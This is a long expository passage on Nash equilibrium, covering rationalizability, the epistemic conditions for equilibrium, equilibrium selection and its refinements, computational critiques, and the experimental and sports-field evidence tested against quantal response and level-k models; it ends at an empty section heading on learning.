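In separate 1984 papers, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce dropped the assumption of a unique prediction and asked what players might do if the game and everyone's rationality were common knowledge. They concluded that players might choose any rationalizable strategy, meaning a best response to some belief about the other player that is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Such a belief gives weight only to strategies that are best responses to some belief of the other player's that meets the same condition. To find the rationalizable strategies, one deletes every strategy that is never a best response, then repeats this in the smaller game until there is nothing left to delete. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) recounts the well-established link between rationalizability and common knowledge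 of rationality.

In some games this is enough to reach an equilibrium:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

The column player earns 1 more from Left than from Right, whatever the row player does, so a rational column player never chooses Right. A row player who thought the probability of Right was above 1/4 would choose Bottom, but one who knows the column player's payoffs and knows that the column player is rational chooses Top. These two steps of reasoning lead to (Top, Left), the only equilibrium.

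In matching pennies, the procedure deletes nothing. The row player, who wins when the coins match, can show heads if they expect the column player to show heads. The column player would show heads if they expected the row player to show tails. The row player would show tails if they expected the column player to show tails, and the column player would show tails if they expected the row player to show heads, which returns to the first step. Every action is therefore rationalizable, and so is every belief about the opponent.

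The battle of the sexes is worse, because there the players want to coordinate. The row player goes to the opera, thinking that the column player expects this and will come too. The column player goes to the football by the same reasoning. Neither has made an error of logic, and both get 0. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* splits Nash's condition into two parts: each player's action is optimal given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs are correct. These two players act optimally given their beliefs, but the beliefs are false, and thinking harder would not have corrected them.

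### Knowing what the others believe

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) examines how much players would have to know for their beliefs to be consistent with each other. It begins with an easy case, in which each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Their actions then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to what the others actually do.

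The players don't even have to believe in each other's rationality. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and 0 otherwise. Each knows that the other will choose D, so both choose D, which is an equilibrium. Yet Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is irrational, because he may consider her equally likely to choose C or D. In that case he should choose C, for an expected payoff of 1 instead of 1/2.

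People rarely know what others are about to do, so the main theorems concern conjectures. A player's conjecture is a probability distribution over the other players' actions, and to "know" something here means to give it probability 1. The theorem for two players has three premises:

- Both players know the payoffs of the game.
- Each knows that the other is rational.
- Each knows the other's conjecture.

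The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Colin thinks that Rowena might choose some action. He knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, and he knows that she is rational, so that action must be a best response to her conjecture. The same holds for any action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose. Each conjecture therefore assigns positive probability only to best responses to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

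Neither player has to know that the other knows any of this, so the theorem involves no infinite chain of reasoning. Many theorists had written that equilibrium depends on common knowledge, and Aumann and Brandenburger admitted that they had too.

In the battle of the sexes, Rowena might go to the opera expecting to meet Colin while he goes to the football expecting to meet her. This could happen even if they knew about each other's rationality to any depth. Knowledge of conjectures prevents it, because if Rowena knew that Colin expected her at the football, she would realise that he was going there. The other premises are necessary too, since Aumann and Brandenburger showed that the theorem fails if players are rational but don't know that about each other. In games with many rationalizable outcomes, though, those other premises alone narrow down the outcomes very little.

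With three or more players, the conditions are harder to meet. Two players may disagree about what a third will do, so no single mixed strategy represents what they both expect. Even if they agree, one of them may think the others' choices are correlated, whereas in a Nash equilibrium players randomise independently.

Another of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples adds an onlooker, Matt, to matching pennies. Matt can bet that the coins will match, which pays 3 if they do and 0 if they don't, or take a sure 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, the bet is worth 1.5, and Matt takes the 2. But suppose Matt believes that the coins will match three times out of four, though he agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is now worth 2.25, so Matt makes it. All three players are rational and agree about the odds for each coin,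 but their beliefs do not form an equilibrium.

Aumann and Brandenburger ruled out such cases with two stronger requirements. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Every player must also know the payoffs and that all the players are rational, but these facts need not be common knowledge. Matt can still make his bet if there is a common prior but only finitely many layers of knowledge about the conjectures, or if the conjectures are common knowledge but there is no common prior.

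To show how a player could know another's conjecture, Aumann and Brandenburger imagined a car buyer who has seen the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman relies on. They said they did not want to make too much of the story. It depends on a large population of earlier customers, and strangers playing a new game once have no such statistics. These players may still "blunder into" an equilibrium, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

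### What a mixed equilibrium describes

Mixed equilibria raise a further difficulty. A player who is certain that the opponent will play their part of a mixed equilibrium is indifferent among the actions in the player's own mixture, and so has no motive to choose the particular probabilities that keep the opponent indifferent too. In matching pennies, for example, if the opponent is equally likely to show heads or tails, always showing heads earns as much on average as tossing a coin.

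On Aumann and Brandenburger's reading, nobody has to choose the equilibrium probabilities. Colin shows heads or tails, and the probability of one half describes Rowena's uncertainty about which. The equilibrium consists of the players' beliefs. This resolves the puzzle, but it also means that the equilibrium of matching pennies neither predicts nor recommends any action.

John Harsanyi offered another answer in 1973, which economists call purification. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons, such as mood. In the battle of the sexes, for example, the row player might get a small bonus a for going to the opera, wherever the column player goes, and the column player might get a similar bonus for going to the football. Each bonus is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and ε, and each player sees only their own.

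Suppose each player goes to their favourite event with probability p. The row player expects 2(1 − p) + a from the opera and p from the football, and so prefers the opera if a is greater than 3p − 2. The probability of that is 1 − (3p − 2)/ε. It must equal p, which gives

p = (2 + ε)/(3 + ε).

p is about 0.697 when ε is 0.3 and about 0.670 when ε is 0.03. As ε shrinks to zero, p approaches 2/3, the probability in the original mixed equilibrium. The players do not randomize, but their choices look random to anyone who cannot see the bonuses. A player is indifferent only if their bonus falls exactly on the threshold.

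Purification gives players a reason to behave as a mixed equilibrium describes. But to know where the threshold is, the row player needs a correct belief, p, about how often the column player goes to the football. Harsanyi's argument doesn't explain how the row player would come to hold that belief.

### Does rationality limit what a player may believe?

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey proposed that a player should simply assign probabilities to what the opponent might do and choose the action with the highest expected payoff, as in any other decision under uncertainty. On this view it hardly matters whether a game is zero-sum or has more than two players, although game theorists had organised their subject around such distinctions. Suppose you are playing matching pennies, where you win 1 if the coins match and lose 1 if they don't.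 If you think your opponent will show heads 60% of the time, you should show heads and expect to gain 0.2 a round, and you don't need to find an equilibrium to work this out.

Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. The normative theory of games describes what follows from that information. Harsanyi added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational.

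Rationalizability shows how much this information constrains a player's beliefs in a particular game. In the game above with the actions Top and Bottom, a row player who considers Left and Right equally likely expects 0.5 from Top and 1.5 from Bottom, so they choose Bottom. The column player chooses Left, which always gives them a higher payoff, and the row player gets 0 instead of 1. Harsanyi's complaint is fair here. In matching pennies, however, common knowledge of rationality excludes no belief about the opponent's action, so Kadane and Larkey's player has ignored no useful information. Harsanyi was right that rationality constrains beliefs, but in many games the constraint is far too weak to single out an equilibrium.

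In *What Is Rational About Nash Equilibria?* (2000), Mathias Risse examined six arguments for playing one's part in a Nash equilibrium when a game is played only once, and concluded that each either fails completely or has very limited scope.

One of the six starts from agreements. If the players could talk beforehand, the argument goes, they would keep only an agreement that was a Nash equilibrium, because only then would nobody gain by breaking it. In 1990 Robert Aumann published a game that shows how little such talk may be worth:

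| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players choosing Risky is an equilibrium, and it gives both their highest payoff. But a player who intends to choose Safe also wants the other to choose Risky, since that raises their own payoff from 7 to 8. Such a player would also agree to (Risky, Risky), so the agreement is no evidence of what either will do.

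Another argument for playing a Nash equilibrium is that players at an equilibrium have nothing to regret. Before the game, this gives a player a reason to play their part in the equilibrium only if they expect the others to play theirs. After the game, players can still have regrets if the equilibrium is mixed. In every round of matching pennies, for example, one player loses and would have won by choosing the other side of the coin.

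Risse also considered the argument that rational players can reconstruct each other's reasoning, so neither should be surprised by what the other does. This is close to Nash's own argument, and both work only if the reasoning leads to one conclusion, but many games have several equilibria.

### Choosing among several equilibria

A principle of rational choice that used only a game's payoffs would have to recommend mirror-image strategies to the two players in the battle of the sexes, because their positions are mirror images. It could not recommend that both go to the opera, because that would favour the row player. The only equilibrium that treats them alike is the mixed one, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3. That is no more than the security level, which a player can guarantee without any assumptions about the other.

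Reinhard Selten introduced refinements of Nash equilibrium that exclude some unreasonable equilibria, such as those that rely on threats nobody would carry out or those that could not survive tiny mistakes by the players. These refinements do not decide between the two pure equilibria of the battle of the sexes, because both satisfy them.

If a game is less symmetrical, its payoffs may favour one equilibrium. Nash himself gave this example in 1951:

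| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both (a, α) and (b, β) are equilibria. Nash wrote that tests showed a tendency towards (a, α), but gave no details. Harsanyi and Selten later developed a criterion called risk dominance, which also selects (a, α). To apply it to a two-by-two game, multiply the amounts each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, and select the equilibrium with the higher product. At (a, α) the row player would lose 5 and the column player 6, for a product of 30. At (b, β) the losses are 3 and 2, for a product of 6.

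In Aumann's game, though, risk dominance selects (Safe, Safe), even though both players prefer (Risky, Risky). The product is 7 × 7 = 49 for (Safe, Safe) and 1 × 1 = 1 for (Risky, Risky). The general theory in Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book gave priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, but Harsanyi later abandoned that rule. At the 1994 seminar with Kuhn and colleagues, Nash called the book very interesting but "somewhat controversial".

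Even a convincing selection criterion is useful to a player only if the opponent applies it too. In Aumann's game, a player who follows the shared interest gets 0 if the opponent follows risk dominance. The players would have to coordinate on a criterion before it could help them coordinate on an equilibrium.

In everyday life, people often rely on custom to choose among equilibria. Drivers in France keep to the right because they expect other drivers to, and nobody could have deduced this from the payoffs. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, surveys theories that treat social norms as devices for selecting equilibria, but doubts that they can fully explain why people feel bound by a norm. The expectation that others will follow the norm may still be enough to select an equilibrium.

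### Costs, faults and unforeseen moves

The objection that Nash equilibrium assumes unrealistic rationality is stronger when finding the best action takes a lot of computation. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) describe a one-player game in which the player sees a long odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. The only Nash equilibrium is to give the right answer, however long the number is, because the standard theory ignores the computation needed to find it. Most people would take the dollar once the number got long enough, and with only one player, beliefs about other players can't explain the difference.

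Halpern and Pass's remedy is to have each player choose a program, formally a Turing machine, instead of a strategy. Payoffs then depend on the programs' running time, memory or other resource use as well as on the actions they produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by being the only one to switch programs. If switching itself reduces a player's payoff by slightly more than ε, an approximate ε-Nash equilibrium becomes an exact one, which explains why players might stay at it.

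*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) applied this idea to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, where defection throughout is the only standard equilibrium outcome. Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 in that round. But a program needs memory to count the rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 2 is worth about 0.70 at the start of a 10-round game and about 0.01 at the start of a 50-round game. If the penalty for this memory use exceeds the discounted gain, counting lowers the player's total payoff, so in a long enough game two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

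A game can also have no equilibrium when running a program reduces a player's payoff. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a program that randomises loses 2 points and any other program loses 1. A player who randomises could always improve by switching to a single action, because some action does at least as well against the opponent and loses one point less. If neither player randomises, at least one of them can win by switching actions. Halpern and Pass proved that equilibria exist under certain conditions, one of which is that randomising doesn't reduce the payoff any further.

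This approach counts the computation used to play, but not the computation used to choose a program. The players know how much running each program would reduce their utility, and they can find the best one without any such loss. Halpern and Pass consider this appropriate for players with a lot of experience. Equilibrium also requires each program to be a best response to the programs the others actually use, which counting computation doesn't guarantee. In a battle of the sexes, two players whose programs need little computation can still fail to coordinate, with one going to the opera and the other to the football.

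Halpern's other criticisms concern players who collude, malfunction or overlook something. Nash's condition covers only deviations by a single player. Suppose everyone in a group gets 1 if all choose 0, but if exactly two people choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium because no one gains by switching to 1 alone, but any two players would gain by switching together. Halpern calls an equilibrium k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating.

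Resilience does not protect players from others who behave unexpectedly. Suppose n people are bargaining and get 2 each if all of them stay, but if anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and the others get 0. Everyone staying is resilient because it gives each person the most they can get, so no coalition wants to leave. But if there are 100 people and each of the other 99 has a 1% chance of leaving by mistake, the probability that they all stay is only about 0.37. Staying then has an expected payoff of about 0.74, so leaving for a certain 1 is better.

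Such surprising behavior is not necessarily a mistake. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared no files, as one would expect from the obvious payoffs, but the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half the responses. Halpern suggests that these hosts may have enjoyed sharing.

A profile is t-immune if up to t players can do anything without making the others worse off, and (k, t)-robust if it is also k-resilient. Nash equilibrium is the (1, 0) case. Immunity reduces how much a player has to know about the others, which none of Halpern's other repairs does. Many games have no profile that is robust beyond the (1, 0) case. A trusted mediator can help, and if there are more than 3k + 3t players, they can replace the mediator by talking among themselves, which takes at least seven players even when k and t are both 1.

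Kalai and Kalai, in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, rank equilibria by how much they depend on others, measured by the number of players who must adopt an equilibrium to sustain it. The ranking ranges from dominant strategies, which are best whatever anyone else does, to ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Players may also be unaware of some of the moves in a game. In Halpern's example, player A can end the game or pass the turn to player B, and passing is worthwhile only if B then makes a particular move. In one equilibrium, A passes and B makes that move. But if A does not know the move exists, A will end the game.

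Halpern's generalised Nash equilibrium specifies a strategy for each player in every version of the game that the player might believe is the real one. Each strategy must be a best response within that version. Such an equilibrium always exists, and it can cover players who suspect there are moves they haven't thought of. Halpern left open what probability a player should assign to an opponent's move that the player has just discovered.

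The complaint about full rationality is therefore correct that reasoning takes effort, which standard equilibrium analysis ignores. It is misleading if it suggests that better reasoners would reliably reach an equilibrium. Perfect reasoners can still choose mismatched actions in the battle of the sexes. In the mass-action interpretation, people reach an equilibrium with hardly any reasoning. Outside games simple enough to solve by deleting dominated strategies, players usually need coordinated beliefs, which must come from communication, custom or experience. The main exception is two-player zero-sum games, where a player can secure the value of the game without coordinated beliefs.

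## Do people play Nash equilibria?

The two interpretations in Nash's thesis lead to different expectations about human players. If people reach an equilibrium by reasoning, they should play it the first time they meet a game. If a population reaches it through experience, its members may start far from it and move closer. Even where people never play the exact equilibrium, it may still correctly predict which way their behaviour shifts when the payoffs change. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

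### The first round of a guessing game

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to the target, p times the average, wins a prize. If p is 2/3, the target can't exceed 66.7, so nobody has a reason to name a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit toward 0, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

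In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play this game for a prize of 20 marks, about $13. In the first round, none of the 67 people who played with p = 2/3 or the 48 who played with p = 1/2 chose 0. The average choices were 37 and 27, so the best choices were about 25 and 13.5, and anyone who had worked out the equilibrium and played it would very probably have lost.

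Nagel suggested that people start from 50, the average if everyone chose at random, and then take a small number of steps. The first step is the best reply to random choices, each later step is the best reply to the one before, and step n gives 50pⁿ. With p = 2/3, the first two steps give 33 and 22. In both versions of the game, almost half the choices were near one of the first two steps, and no more than a tenth were at the third or beyond.

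The equilibrium is 0 for both values of p, but people chose clearly lower numbers when p was 1/2, so the equilibrium does not account for a systematic difference in how people play. These choices do not show how far people are able to reason, because when p is 2/3, a player who understands the game perfectly but expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose 22.

### Changing the payoffs but not the equilibrium

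Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, looked for this kind of failure in ten games that people played only once. For each game, they found payoffs at which behaviour was close to a Nash prediction, then changed the payoffs so that behaviour no longer matched the prediction.

One of the ten is the traveller's dilemma. An airline has lost identical items belonging to two travellers and asks each to claim between 180 and 300 cents. It pays both the lower claim, but adds a reward R for the lower claimant and takes R from the higher one. If both claim 300, either could get 299 + R by claiming 299 instead. As long as R is more than 1, a traveller gains by undercutting the other by a cent at every matching pair of claims above 180, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

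When R was 180, nearly 80% of Goeree and Holt's subjects claimed 180. When R was 5, about the same share claimed 300. The average claim rose from 201 to 280, although the equilibrium was the same. A high claim was less risky with the smaller R, because a traveller who claims 300 against someone who claims 180 gets 175 if R is 5 but nothing if R is 180.

Their version of matching pennies began with these payoffs, in cents:

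| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Goeree and Holt then changed the row player's payoff at (Top, Left) from 80 to 320 in one game and to 44 in another. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities keep the other player indifferent, so they depend only on the other player's payoffs. The column player's payoffs stayed the same, so the row player should choose Top half the time in all three games, while the column player's probabilities should change.

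| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The row players went after the 320 and avoided the 44, as most people would guess but contrary to the equilibrium prediction. The column players shifted in the predicted direction and by nearly the predicted amount. This is fair evidence that equilibrium can help predict changes in behaviour, but the column players probably had a different motive from the one in the theory. At the equilibrium they would have been indifferent between Left and Right. Against row players who chose Top 96% of the time, Right earned about 78 and Left about 42, so they had a strong reason to choose Right.

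Since each person played once, the experiment cannot tell us whether the row players would have learned to do something else.

### What repetition changes

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. In the three groups with p = 1/2, the medians fell from 17, 30 and 14 in the first round to 2, 0.57 and 0.33 in the fourth. In that last round more than half the players named numbers below 1, though only three of the 48 named exactly 0. With p = 2/3 the medians fell more slowly, to between 3 and 10. In a version with p = 4/3, where everyone naming 100 is an equilibrium, 68% of players named 100 in the last round.

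The players approached the equilibrium without reasoning more deeply. In every round, the most common choice was still about two steps below the starting point, if the starting point is taken to be the previous round's average instead of 50. Nagel found that a cruder rule described the changes better: players whose number had been too high relative to the last average aimed lower relative to the next one, and those whose number had been too low aimed higher. About 73% of the adjustments fitted this rule. This looks much more like Nash's mass-action story than his rationalistic one, since the players barely changed how they thought.

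Nagel cites two other laboratory games in which early play was far from equilibrium and later play approached it: a market with ten buyers and one seller, and a game about providing a public good. But in experiments on a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, and on the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the pot grow, outcomes stayed far from equilibrium even after practice.

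### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

A laboratory session may simply be too short for anyone to become good at a game that rewards unpredictability. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, therefore turned to professional tennis. They treated each point as a small zero-sum game in which the server aims left or right and the receiver leans left or right. Payoffs are probabilities of winning the point. Their illustration gives the server these chances:

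| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| **Serve right** | 0.73 | 0.49 |

If the receiver leans left 2/3 of the time, the server wins 65% of points with either serve. In equilibrium the server serves left about 53% of the time, which leaves the receiver indifferent too.

Walker and Wooders tested whether servers won equally often in both directions, because they could not check whether players mixed in the right proportions without observing the real probabilities or which way a receiver leaned. From videotapes of ten important men's matches, they built 40 data sets containing 3,026 serves, with each set covering one server on one side of the court. Win rates differed significantly between directions at the 5% level in one data set, while chance alone would produce about two. A joint test of all 40 found no evidence of a difference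 (p = 0.852).

By contrast, the same joint test overwhelmingly rejected equal win rates in a well-known laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times for a nickel a round.

Equal win rates are mainly evidence about how the receiver plays. If the receiver leans left with the equilibrium frequency, the server wins equally often with any mix of serves, including one that a cleverer receiver could exploit. The test can also miss errors by the receiver. In the illustration above, a receiver who leaned left only half the time would let the server win 68.5% of points when serving left and 61% when serving right. Walker and Wooders calculated that their joint test would detect this error only 58% of the time.

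Equilibrium also requires each serve to be independent of earlier ones, but the players switched direction too often, as people usually do when they try to be random. O'Neill's subjects did so even more.

*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found support for both predictions in football. The data covered 1,417 penalties, with 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who were each involved in at least 30. Penalty takers scored equally often with their different kicks, with significant differences for only two kickers, and their choices did not depend on earlier ones. But a kicker rarely meets the same goalkeeper twice, and the right mixture depends on who is in goal, so this analysis pools different games.

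*Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) dealt with both the pooling and the weak tests by using ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 tennis matches. Because the test includes a random element, the researchers ran it many times and recorded how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5% level. It never rejected them for men's first serves, but it did in 45% of runs for women's first serves. The women's deviation came from matches where the receiver was ranked below the median, and their results were close to equilibrium when the receiver was a top player. Both men and women still showed serial correlation, though higher-ranked men showed less.

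Better players are closer to equilibrium, which is good evidence that experience, or the selection of people who play well, produces equilibrium play. It is doubtful whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar games. Gauriot and colleagues recount that one laboratory study reported that professional footballers played abstract games according to equilibrium, but a later team could not replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the study's own data contradicted its conclusion.

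### The same sport, the opposite conclusion

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) rejects equilibrium play for most of the elite servers it studies. It adds a third serve direction, at the receiver's body, and allows for muscle memory, meaning that a serve's chance of success may depend on where the previous two went. It also analyzes whole service games, because small advantages on each point accumulate. Raising a server's share of points won from 50% to 55% raises the share of service games won from 50% to 62.3%.

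Anderson and colleagues then calculated the best sequence of serves against each opponent. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic had gone on receiving as before. They do not recommend the strategy, because it never randomises and a receiver would eventually notice. But if the estimated probabilities are right, Nadal's serves were not a best response to the way Djokovic was receiving. In the paper's structural models, most of the loss comes from mistaken beliefs about these probabilities, and little from failures in acting on those beliefs.

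If muscle memory makes a repeat serve to the same spot more likely to succeed, or easier to return, an equilibrium server should take the last serve into account. The serial correlation that Walker and Wooders counted against equilibrium is then compatible with it, and the equal win rates they found may come from averaging over situations that differ.

Fudenberg and Levine described in 2007 why equilibrium play is hard to test outside the laboratory, where an analyst doesn't know the players' payoffs. If the payoffs were known to be constant, a change in play would show that the players were not repeating one fixed equilibrium. But the payoffs may have changed, or the players may be in equilibrium in some larger dynamic game. Without assumptions about payoffs, almost any behaviour is compatible with some equilibrium. Tennis is about as favourable a test case as one could find, because it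 is zero-sum and everybody can see who won the point, but researchers who have studied hundreds of thousands of serves still disagree about whether the players are in equilibrium.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists and psychologists have developed several models to replace or repair Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the idea that everyone's beliefs are correct but dropped the assumption that everyone chooses a best response. In their model, people make mistakes, and they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual version uses the logit formula:

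sᵢ(a) = exp[λ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)] / Σ exp[λ uᵢ(a′, s₋ᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions a′. The precision λ measures how strongly people react to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a best response. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a profile in which every player's strategy satisfies the formula given the strategies of the others.

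Take matching pennies with the payoff of 320, and set λ to 0.05 with payoffs in cents. The solution is Top with probability 0.818 and Left with probability 0.219, which one can check in two steps:

- If the column player chooses Left with probability 0.219, Top earns about 101.3 and Bottom 71.2. The difference is 30.1, and exp(0.05 × 30.1) is about 4.5, so the row player chooses Top 4.5 times as often as Bottom. That makes the probability of Top 0.818.
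- If the row player chooses Top with probability 0.818, Left earns 47.3 and Right 72.7. The difference is 25.4, and exp(0.05 × 25.4) is about 3.6, so the column player chooses Right 3.6 times as often as Left. That makes the probability of Left 0.219.

Unlike Nash equilibrium, the model explains why row players favour Top. Column players sometimes choose Left by mistake, which makes Top worth choosing because it then pays 320. But 96% of row players chose Top, and no value of λ raises the prediction in this game above about 85%. The predictions also depend on the units of payment. If the same payoffs were measured in dollars and λ stayed at 0.05, the model would predict that everyone chooses almost at random.

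Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) raised a serious objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They proved that if the analyst can choose any distribution for the players' errors, some QRE fits any behaviour in any game, so a good fit is not evidence for QRE. The objection does not apply to the logit version with a fixed λ, as its failure to reach 96% illustrates. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* argues that much weaker restrictions are enough. If the response functions satisfy four intuitive axioms, QRE rules out a good deal of possible behaviour in asymmetric matching pennies, whatever the functions' exact formula.

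### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Another family of models still assumes that players best-respond to their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are correct. In a level-k model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players best-respond to level 0, level-2 players best-respond to level 1, and so on. Nagel's steps are an example.

In matching pennies with the 320 payoff, a level-1 row player expects Left half the time, so Top is worth 180 and Bottom 60, and the player chooses Top. A level-1 column player expects Top half the time, is indifferent, and randomises. A level-2 row player expects the column player to randomise, and so also chooses Top. A level-2 column player expects Top and chooses Right. If 8% of people are at level 0, 24% at level 1 and 68% at level 2, row players choose Top 96% of the time and column players choose Left 16% of the time, the same frequencies that Goeree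 and Holt observed.

An exact fit means little when two adjustable shares have only two numbers to match, so predicting another game is a better test. In the game with the payoff of 44, the same shares imply 4% Top and 84% Left, and the observed figures were 8% and 80%. This is a success, but a modest one, because the second game is close to a mirror image of the first.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players at each level respond to a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions. This is more plausible than the simpler model's assumption that a level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1. The model usually assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, so its only parameter is τ, the average level. If τ is 1.5, level-2 players think that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the guessing game with p = 2/3, they expect an average of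 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and name 26.7, while a level-2 player in the simpler model names 22.2.

### Which model predicts best?

Most studies in this literature fitted models to data the researchers had already seen, which tends to make more flexible models look better. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten published data sets on two-player games, estimated each model on part of the data, and scored it by the probability it assigned to the choices in the rest.

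Nash equilibrium predicted people's play less accurately than the behavioural models did. The best existing model was quantal level-k, which combines limited steps of reasoning with logit errors. It did best on the pooled data and best or nearly best on each separate set, so people seem to have two distinct tendencies: they reason only a few steps, and they make a mistake less often the more payoff it would lose them. However, the model's estimated parameters made little sense as descriptions of how people think. Wright and Leyton-Brown then built a simpler model, a cognitive hierarchy with logit errors, which predicted even better.

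Their results also cast doubt on the plain cognitive hierarchy. Its inventors had recommended setting τ to 1.5, which puts 22% of people at level 0, where they choose at random. The pooled data give a τ between 0.51 and 0.59, and a τ of 0.55 puts about 58% of people at level 0. So many subjects are unlikely to be ignoring their payoffs. The model doesn't allow for errors, so it probably counts ordinary mistakes as random play.

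Level-0 players need not play at random. A follow-up paper, *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016), studies players who form no beliefs about their opponent but still choose with some care, for example by picking the action with the best worst-case payoff. A model's assumptions about level-0 players affect all its other predictions, because every higher level responds to how those players act.

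*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, with more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games that were new to the players. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did, so those theories miss regularities in how people play. Zhu and colleagues then restricted the network until they could interpret it, and found that how well people respond to payoffs and how far they reason about others depend on how complex the game is. Using a single λ or a single distribution of levels for all games is therefore a simplification, and a person who seems to be a level-2 thinker in one game may not be one in another.

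### Predicting people who learn

All these comparisons concern how people play a game the first time. For repeated play, Erev and Roth (2007) argued in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* that very simple learning rules predict people's behavior well. The paper was one of the replies to Shoham and colleagues and addressed the descriptive agenda.

In one of their models, a player keeps a score q for each action and updates it after every round,

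q ← (1 − w) q + w x,

where x is what the action paid, or would have paid, in that round. The player then chooses actions by a logit formula based on the scores, with choices closer to random when recent regret has been high. The weight w is 0.45, so the last round counts for 45% of the score, the round before for 25%, and a round five before the last for only about 2%. The player never considers how today's choice might affect anyone's behaviour tomorrow.

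Erev, Roth and co-workers took the parameters of a learning model from experiments on individual decisions, with no opponents, and used the model to predict behaviour in ten randomly selected constant-sum games. They measured accuracy as the number of pairs of people one would have to watch playing a game to predict the next pair equally well. This number was 16.7 for the learning model and 1.17 for Nash equilibrium, so equilibrium was slightly more useful than watching one pair. Similar models have predicted behaviour both in games where people quickly converge to equilibrium and in games where they stay far from it.

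Rules of this kind fail when people try to influence each other. Erev and Roth describe an experiment in which pairs played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 300 rounds without knowing when it would end. In the last 50 rounds they cooperated 65% of the time, although a player who only tracks past payoffs should learn to defect. When the experimenter instead put people in groups of four and changed the pairings at random after every round, cooperation in the last 50 rounds fell to 15%. Equilibrium reasoning correctly predicts that cooperation would fall, as Fudenberg and Levine's argument about random matching would suggest. It doesn't predict the cooperation rates, because the folk theorem allows too many outcomes for regular partners, and some people still cooperated when they could not count on meeting the same partner again.

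## Can learning reach a Nash equilibrium in every game?

With practice, people approach equilibrium in the guessing game but not in the centipede game. Learning algorithms have a similarly mixed record. Several simple rules reach a Nash equilibrium in particular families of games, but after seventy years nobody has found a practical rule that does so in every game. Since 2003, economists and computer scientists have proved that some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, although their results are narrower than some summaries suggest.

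### Games in which simple rules converge

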